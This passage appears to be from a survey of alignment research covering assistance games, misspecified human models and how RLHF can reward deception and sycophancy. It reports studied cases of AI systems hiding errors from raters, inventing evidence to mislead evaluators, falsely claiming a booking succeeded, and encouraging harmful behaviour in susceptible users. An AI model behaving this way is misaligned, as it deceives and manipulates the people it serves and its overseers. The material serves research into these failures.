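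#### Learners designed to influence people

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the original picture. It proposes that a machine should model the person's trust, expectations and comfort, and deliberately shape them. The machine's reward has two components, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction. For instance, a robot might slow down to rebuild a user's trust.

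Tsoi and colleagues argue that machines influence people anyway, and that designers cannot limit an influence they leave out of the model. Carroll and colleagues agree that ignoring influence doesn't remove it. But Tsoi and colleagues also make the person's satisfaction a target. In Alice's case, this recreates the original problem, because soothing her worries raises her satisfaction. They suggest that a machine might sometimes pleasantly surprise people by exceeding their low expectations, but this would give the machine a reason to keep those expectations low.

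They recognise that a machine able to influence someone's state of mind for the better can use the same means for the worse, a danger they call *influential inseparability*. They mention two safeguards, limits on how quickly the machine may change a person's trust and penalties for reducing autonomy, but do not specify either. A design can also model influence openly without the user being told about it. Alice could judge the assistant's reassurance quite differently if she knew it was choosing its words to keep her satisfied.

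## Simulations and user studies of learners with a model of the human

The assistance games in the theoretical literature have only a few possible goals, so theorists can solve them by hand. The first working assistants were built for games with only slightly more, fewer than 20 each, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and tested it with real players.

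### Building houses in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things from cubic blocks. In the researchers' version, a person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). The planned house, θ, appears as a transparent blueprint that only the person can see. They share a reward of +1 for every block either of them places or removes correctly, and −1 for every mistake. The assistant cannot ask questions, so it has to infer the plan from what the person builds.

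Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it didn't help the person. Much of the shared reward came from the person's actions, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint sometimes lost a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

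Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network takes in the history of the game and gives four outputs: the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house, the probability of each action the person might take next, a set of promising actions for the assistant, and an estimate of future reward. The program then plans by tree search:

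1. It picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible blueprints.
4. It repeats these steps from the new state until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward.

After many such runs, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. Averaging over blueprints makes the assistant cautious. If there is a 60 percent chance that a cell should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 40 percent, it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to wait for the person's next moves.

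#### The simulated players

Training requires far more games than people could play, so the researchers also needed a human model. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with help from an experienced player. They compared eight human models of three kinds. Two used reinforcement learning to maximize the reward for building the house, and one of these approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. Three learned to imitate the recorded players. The other three combined imitation with tree search, so they planned ahead but still acted much as people do.

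| Human model | Error in predicting real players (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with tree search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitator | 1.89 | 41% |
| Best imitator with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The human model closest to the field's standard assumption predicted real players worst. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models also did worst with other simulated players. The models that only imitated people predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used imitation with search for their final assistant.

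The human model stays fixed while the assistant trains. The assistant therefore learns the best response to one simulated player rather than half of an optimal pair, so no one has to program the human. The next table gives results on houses the assistant had not seen in training.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
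| Imitator | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitator | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitator | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitator with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitator with search | Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitator with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

#### The study with real players

Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with a skilled human helper. The order was random, and they did not know how the helpers differed. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections, such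 as by removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two misplaced ones. The sample is small, but the difference in ratings between the two trained assistants is well outside the margin of error.

### The claim about deception

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that assistance games remove the incentives for deception that RLHF creates, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward function and not on human feedback. In their training runs, the score is independent of human feedback by design, since the simulator has the blueprint and counts the correct blocks.

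The argument therefore depends on being able to measure success under the true θ during training without relying on a person's opinion, which is easy for a Minecraft house but hard for career advice. It also depends on the assistant being unable to change θ, and on the designers having written the rest of the reward function correctly. A footnote in the paper shows how easily this last condition can fail. To reduce noise, the researchers rewarded some of the PPO assistants only for their own blocks. They note that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might get more reward by preventing the person from acting and placing the blocks itself.

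Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant that fully shares the person's goals may still hide information when each player sees only part of the world. In the Minecraft game, both players see every block, the assistant can't send messages, and the blueprint stays on the person's screen. The assistant could build badly or get in the way, but it couldn't raise its score by creating a false impression. The researchers also didn't train an assistant on people's approval for comparison, explaining that RLHF is hard to apply here because people can't easily judge whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The claim about deception therefore rests on the definition of the game, and the experiment could not have exposed a failure. A test of the claim would hide part of the house from the player and include an assistant trained on players' ratings.

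Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. They expect less deception because fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge. But the judge then takes the place of the blueprint, so an assistant that can mislead the judge again has an incentive to deceive. For programming, they suggest an alternative that is closer to the Minecraft case, which is to score the code on tests that the user cannot see.

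### Wrong human models

AssistanceZero's designers could choose their human model by checking it against recordings of players. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups studied what happens when a human model is wrong, mostly using simulated people whose true reward functions the researchers knew.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various systematic biases. When the learner knew which bias a person had, some biases made the reward function harder to infer and others made it easier. A learner that always assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational did much worse, and this loss was far larger than the differences between the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

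#### Overestimating reliability

A learner can also have the right kind of model but the wrong β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person who prefers tea takes coffee by mistake. A learner that started at even odds and assumes β = 1 lowers its probability that the person prefers tea to 0.27, while one that assumes β = 5 lowers it to 0.007. More generally, when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains a best fit whatever β the learner assumes, so assuming too low a β mainly makes the learner slower to become confident.

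Underestimating people's reliability hurts a learner that also chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable when comparing two routes (β = 10) and very unreliable when demonstrating one (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β. They told people what to want, collected some feedback, and found the β that fitted it best. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which were easy. In simulations, a fitted β also partly compensated for short-sightedness but not for optimism, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because optimists' behaviour did not look like noisy choice at any value of β.

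#### How much damage a small error does

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first proved that a nearly correct human model does not always give a nearly correct reward function. When actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, a tiny change in the model can make the error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible error. But the proof places the person's bias at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

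Their second theorem is more encouraging. With θ* for the true reward parameter, θ̃ for the learner's estimate, π* for the person's policy and π̃ for the human model,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

The left side is the average squared error in the reward parameter. KL measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the person's actual ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes it more attractive. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition. Small model errors did not lead to large reward errors in the researchers' experiments, which used simulated biases in grids and both simulated and real players of a spacecraft-landing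 game.

The bound covers wrong discount factors and false beliefs about what actions do, the same errors for which Skalse and Abate found no guarantee. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, while Skalse and Abate's worst cases rely on reward functions that the data cannot distinguish. Hong and colleagues also measure only the distance between reward parameters, and acknowledge that a small difference could lead to very bad behaviour in an unfavourable new environment.

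#### Learning the biases, and a later trial

Another option is to learn people's biases from data. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and others proposed doing this in 2019 with demonstrations from many similar tasks, but concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. This difficulty is to be expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Researchers had long assumed that false beliefs distort people's feedback. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants helped plan a route for a character named Elfie, who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw Elfie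 walk.

Participants who read that the ground was stable gave feedback that favoured more direct routes. The total difference was about one standard deviation. Between a third and just over half of it came through changes in their estimates of the risk of slipping, and the researchers did not identify what explained the rest. A learner that assumed everybody knew the true state of the ground would mistake this difference in belief for a difference in values.

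The effect did not differ detectably between choosing one of two routes, correcting a route, and interrupting a plan, so switching between these kinds of feedback would not have removed the error. Shaheen and colleagues add that interaction may not correct a user's mistaken belief, because a cautious user may never let the machine try the action that would disprove it. They changed users' beliefs with blunt instructions and did not fit reward functions to the feedback, so the size of the resulting error in everyday use is unknown.

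### People who are still learning

Most human models assume that people choose the same way throughout, but people improve with practice and discover what they like by trying things. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner that accounts for this can sometimes infer more about a person's preferences because the person is still learning. Suppose each of two buttons delivers an apple or a banana at random. A person who knows this may press either one, so their choice reveals nothing about which fruit they like. A person who is still learning what the buttons do, and gets an apple, will tend to press the same button again if they like apples and the other one if they don't.

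In a second test, Giles and Chan used four reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, so someone who has finished learning behaves the same under all of them. A simulated person who was still learning behaved differently under each, and the observer could identify the right one given enough demonstrations. But in a larger grid, demonstrators who were still learning were more informative only when their choices were noisy, while reliable demonstrators revealed more after they had finished learning.

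Ignoring learning was much worse than modelling it imperfectly. The grid had 25 possible reward functions, so the observer began with a probability of 4 percent on the true one. An observer that wrongly assumed the person's behaviour was settled had barely improved on this after 181 demonstrations. In a typical case, an observer that expected learning but misjudged how the person learned still reached at least 20 percent over a wide range of assumptions. The early demonstrations did the most to mislead the observer that ignored learning, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before collecting data.

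*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) put such a person into an assistance game. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option based on the payoffs so far, and the robot decides which option to take. The robot sees the suggestions but not the payoffs. It can stop the person from abandoning a good option after one unlucky result, or make them try an option they have neglected. To do this well, it has to track what the person probably believes at each point, as well as a fixed θ. The researchers trained a neural network with memory to do this, using simulated people who followed simple learning rules.

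Hardly anyone in AI safety built on this work. Assistance games were hard to apply to large models, and by 2022 developers had settled on RLHF. Theoretical work has since returned to the question. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer watching someone whose choices approach either the best fixed choice or a Boltzmann-rational policy. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that none are possible in other cases.

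### Goals that emerge in conversation

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) removes the fixed list of possible goals that even a Minecraft game with 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints has. Its *open-universe assistance games* replace θ with a changing set of goals, each written as a sentence. For example, someone may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied.

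Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so the researchers built an approximation called GOOD. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and discards unlikely ones. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs by how well they fit the conversation, and uses the wins and losses to estimate how likely each set is. Another call to a language model chooses the next action or question.

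Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robot tasks and programming, with language models playing the users and judging the results. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. GOOD's much higher interpretability scores mean little, because the scoring rules penalised any system that did not display its goals.

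In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing candidate goals in pairs identified the right answer every time it was among the candidates, while simpler ways of querying the model succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33 percent of the time, no better than answering directly from the question (37 percent). Ranking goals is thus easier than generating them, and the method fails when the right goal is not among the candidates. Milli and colleagues' robot had a similar problem when its model left out features that people cared about.

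The reward in this framework also depends on the goals the person has at the time, which the assistant's actions can affect. It is close to the real-time reward that led Bob to believe in conspiracy theories. An assistant that optimised it over a long conversation could get more reward by encouraging goals that are easy to satisfy. GOOD is not trained to maximise this reward, so the experiments do not test for this problem.

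### Ambiguous requests

Ordinary language models usually have no separate estimate of what the user wants, and they often guess. In *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) describe models picking one interpretation of an ambiguous request without saying so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) removed information from long tasks and let models question a simulated user. The models varied widely in how well they recovered. Some asked poor questions, some asked too many, and some misread the answers.

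In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) found that language models identify the intended task only 22 to 32 percent of the time. They took fully specified tasks and had a language model play a user who starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" for a particular toy excavator. The assistant could talk with this user for up to 15 turns before starting work. The researchers then checked whether the assistant ranked the true task first among 15 similar ones. Guessing would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

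| Setting | Opening request | Who asked the questions | True task ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Vague | 14 models, average | 22% |
| Professional work | Vague | 14 models, average | 28% |
| Command-line programming | Vague | 14 models, average | 32% |
| Shopping, five products | Detailed | Median model | about 25% |
| Shopping, five products | Detailed | Best model | 37% |
| Shopping, five products | Detailed | People | 48% |

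The range of 22 to 32 percent covers averages in three settings, while individual models ranged from 7 to 61 percent. People's 48 percent comes from an easier condition with more detailed requests, so it is best compared with the 25 and 37 percent in that condition. The human figure comes from 50 conversations about five products and has a standard error of 7 points. The models date from early 2026 or before and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so newer systems may do better.

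The models were weak at asking questions rather than at making inferences from the answers. GPT-5.4 typically began work after one or two turns. When the researchers gave the models conversations that people had conducted, the median model's success rate rose to 49.5 percent. Reinforcement learning helped a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, somewhat. Its success rate in shopping rose from 15 to 24 percent, and the share of cases in which it was confident but wrong fell from 53 to 19 percent.

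### What simulated people leave out

With a simulated user, researchers can run thousands of conversations in which the right answer is known. Dai and colleagues checked their simulator by replacing it with real people, and the assistants' success rates were nearly the same (41 percent with people and 42 percent with the simulator). But these people were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. The check therefore supports the results for detailed requests but not the results for vague ones, including the 22 to 32 percent. Changing how the simulated user's intentions developed also changed the scores considerably. Dai and colleagues list what their simulator does not fully capture, including real uncertainty, changes of mind, frustration with the assistant and reluctance to reveal private information.

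A learner can exploit the same gaps during training. If a simulated person never tires of questions or takes offence, training doesn't discourage the assistant from behaviour that would annoy a real person. AssistanceZero's simulated players were based on recordings of five people, none of whom had played with an AI assistant. The study with 16 new players tested whether the assistant's help would carry over to real people, and it largely did.

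That study could not show whether an assistant changes what people want, however, because the researchers assigned every player a house to build. Ghosal and colleagues and Shaheen and colleagues also told participants what to aim for. Researchers assign goals because they need to know θ to score the learner. An assistant that persuaded a player to settle for a simpler house would have lost points, because it was scored against the assigned house. In ordinary use no house is assigned, so the player's satisfaction with the simpler one would look like success.

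## Training experiments: language models rewarded by human approval

Laidlaw and colleagues could score their Minecraft assistant against a blueprint. Most questions have no comparable standard for a good answer, so RLHF scores a language model by whether people approve of what it writes. This implicitly assumes that people approve of an answer to the extent that it is valuable. That assumption can fail because people cannot see everything the system did, miss mistakes, or like being agreed with.

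### Rating what can be seen

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed raters who see only part of what happened. Their rater sees an observation o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s behind it, and compares options by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats the rater as having seen everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns

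G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the rater considers possible, G is the true total reward, and o(s) is what the rater sees when s happens. A policy trained on G_obs maximises how good its work looks.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software and a rater who reads the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and a failed one −4, or −5 if the assistant has hidden the error message, because the user then doesn't know what to fix. Not trying is worth 0. Half of all attempts fail. An empty log could mean the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A rater who gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.2 will value an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

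| Assistant's choice | True expected value | Expected value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −1 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The assistant learns to hide errors because doing so looks best to the rater. The incentive disappears only if the rater gives a hidden failure a probability above 0.8, because an empty log then looks worse than an error message. Lang and colleagues call this behavior *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the assistant's policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does and makes the rater overestimate its results by more.

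A suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose another package installs correctly 90 percent of the time and leaves no log when it does. The assistant can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but lowers the value of a success from 6 to 5 because the user has to read the log. A failure is worth −4 and always shows an error. So an empty log means either that the installation succeeded without detailed logging or that the assistant never attempted it.

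| Assistant's choice | True expected value | As seen by a rater who gives a quiet success 50% | As seen by a rater who gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Install with the default log | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Install with the detailed log | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The doubtful rater teaches the assistant to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the assistant gives up true value so that the rater underestimates its work less. The trusting rater teaches the assistant to install nothing. The default installation never looks best to the rater, whatever their level of trust, because doing nothing leaves the same empty log as a successful default installation without the risk of an error message.

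Lang and colleagues assumed that events fully determine what the rater sees. They proved that if a policy is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation.

The problem here is that the human model is wrong. The learning process is not riggable, because the comparisons already cover every outcome and the learned reward function is the same whatever the assistant does afterwards. The raters were also mathematical models, so the theorem proves that an incentive exists but not how strongly it affects real training.

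### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

People can also have all the material in front of them but too little time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's work on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

In the question-answering task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, recruited through a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

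Their verdicts were used to measure the result, not to train the model. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against one of two reward models, one fitted to earlier human evaluations of the same kind of argument and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, people in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

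The proportion of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved of more of them.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
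| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they had not become careless. After RLHF, the reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

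#### The failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reading task had been nearly impossible. The program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models received no passage. The policy therefore had little chance of answering correctly, and the reward model could not detect when it did, so training could mainly improve how persuasive the answers were.

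They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the full passages and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 percent. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose. In their rerun of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, so that decline must have depended on something besides the missing passages.

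Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found milder truncation in the programming task, where a limit on the length of programs may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators don't see everything either. But the original paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention these limits.

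These models did mislead the evaluators, and the training on true correctness shows that a flawed reward was responsible. But the experiment no longer supports an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a competent developer would try to give the model enough text to answer the question. It is best read as a severe case of the problem Lang and colleagues analyze, in which the judge sees only the argument. As in their analysis, the model of the human was wrong, but the policy could not steer its reward in a single pass of training.

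### Training on users' ratings

Ratings from users are free, so developers have a reason to train on them repeatedly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this practice in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models prompted to play all of the users and rate the replies.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. They collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations, trained it towards the approved conversations and away from the disapproved ones, and repeated the process with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

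| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the error, which the user can't see | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
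| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only a few of the therapy users susceptible. The background descriptions typically implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rated good advice highly. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise the rest properly. When the researchers gave the trained model two openings that differed only in the user's character, it encouraged harmful behaviour in one user but not the other. The effect did not depend on the descriptions calling anyone gullible.

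A model can learn to give bad advice to a small susceptible group because it can treat people differently. Suppose each rating is +1 or −1, and 2 percent of users reward bad advice while the others reward good advice. Good advice for everybody averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and bad advice for everybody averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart can average 1 by giving each group the advice it rewards. The gain over good advice for everybody is only 0.04, but no user's rating falls to offset it.

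#### What the attempted remedies did

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into every round. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. The tests were a poor guide to that behaviour. Training on the ratings often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2 percent of the therapy users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

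They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the assistant learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through.

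The researchers wrote the susceptible users' tastes into the simulation, so the study shows how such ratings affect training but not how many people would give them. Williams and colleagues call the advice scenario unrealistic because every user who took the harmful action had a good experience. The simulated conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

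A wrong human model explains the result in the therapy and political conversations, because the users wanted agreement before the assistant wrote anything. The booking and advice conversations show both faults, because users give their ratings after the assistant has changed what they believe or do, as in Taylor's two-model machine.

Carroll co-wrote both this study and Chandna and colleagues' criticism of Wen and colleagues. The two are consistent, because Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid evaluators from users. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems (OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy). They doubt only that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on paid evaluators' judgements.

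### How much preference data rewards agreement

Whether ordinary RLHF encourages sycophancy depends on which answers people prefer in the comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how a preference for agreement affects the reward model and, through it, the language model's behaviour. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k × reward), where k measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

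Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer gets 1 more reward than every correction. With k = 1, it will agree in

0.2 × e / (0.2 × e + 0.8) ≈ 40 percent

of cases after training, and with k = 3, in about 83 percent. The raters' preference has not changed between these two cases. Stronger optimisation has simply turned the same preference into more sycophancy. A model that never agreed with the claim beforehand would be unaffected, because there would be nothing to multiply.

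Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons even when correcting answers get the higher average reward. In a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. They then choose it in 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average. How often raters choose the agreeing answer is therefore not enough to predict the effect of training.

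To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

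Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, directly examined people's choices in three datasets. Their automated grader, which matched human labels about 92 percent of the time, also judged whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

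| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest and often appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people reward it. But Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and their preference for agreement was about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even data full of valid claims could wrongly teach a model that agreement itself earns reward.

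Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then holds the misconception that the answer should correct. The result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. Both studies are about errors in the human model, not about steering of the learning process.

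### Correcting the human model

The most direct remedy is to tell the learner what the rater believed. In the first installation example, a learner that knows the rater's suspicions can work out that

0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.8 × (value of not trying) = −1.

The true values, −5 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 3 and −2. A learner that settled on the second pair would still hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty about the values the *ambiguity*, and it persists even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater. In other cases there is no ambiguity, and they proved that small errors in the learner's assumptions about the rater's beliefs then cause only small errors in the learned values.

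Lang and colleagues tried the method on four versions of the installation examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard learning failed in all four. The learner that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which would not be given for real raters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes this requirement in theory by replacing the exact model of the rater's beliefs with one broad enough to represent every reward function and pattern of feedback that the true model allows.

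Another approach is to give the rater more information. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback only after the rater sees a simulated outcome of following the system's advice. A traveller who believes a false report of a booking would approve of it immediately, but not after arriving at the airport without a ticket. The delay removes the reward for creating false expectations, as long as the simulation includes the relevant consequences. As with final reward, it gives less protection when the system has changed the person's values.

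#### Changing the reward

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example with the false claim, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps agreement at 20 percent. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that such penalties reduce sycophancy, but nobody has yet compared this minimal version with cruder ones. The correction also requires a detector that identifies agreement with false claims, and training may lead the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

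They suggest that their results support replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can also introduce sycophancy. They searched for desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, then trained a small model using scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rules that emphasised these values. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the effect depends on how developers write the rules.

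#### Automated searches for a fix

Developers can also train sycophancy away without correcting the human model that led to it. Researchers have begun to automate this work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, report that an AI agent lowered rates of sycophancy and other failures with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents each worked on one of ten failures in small open models. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, and used the score to plan the next attempt.

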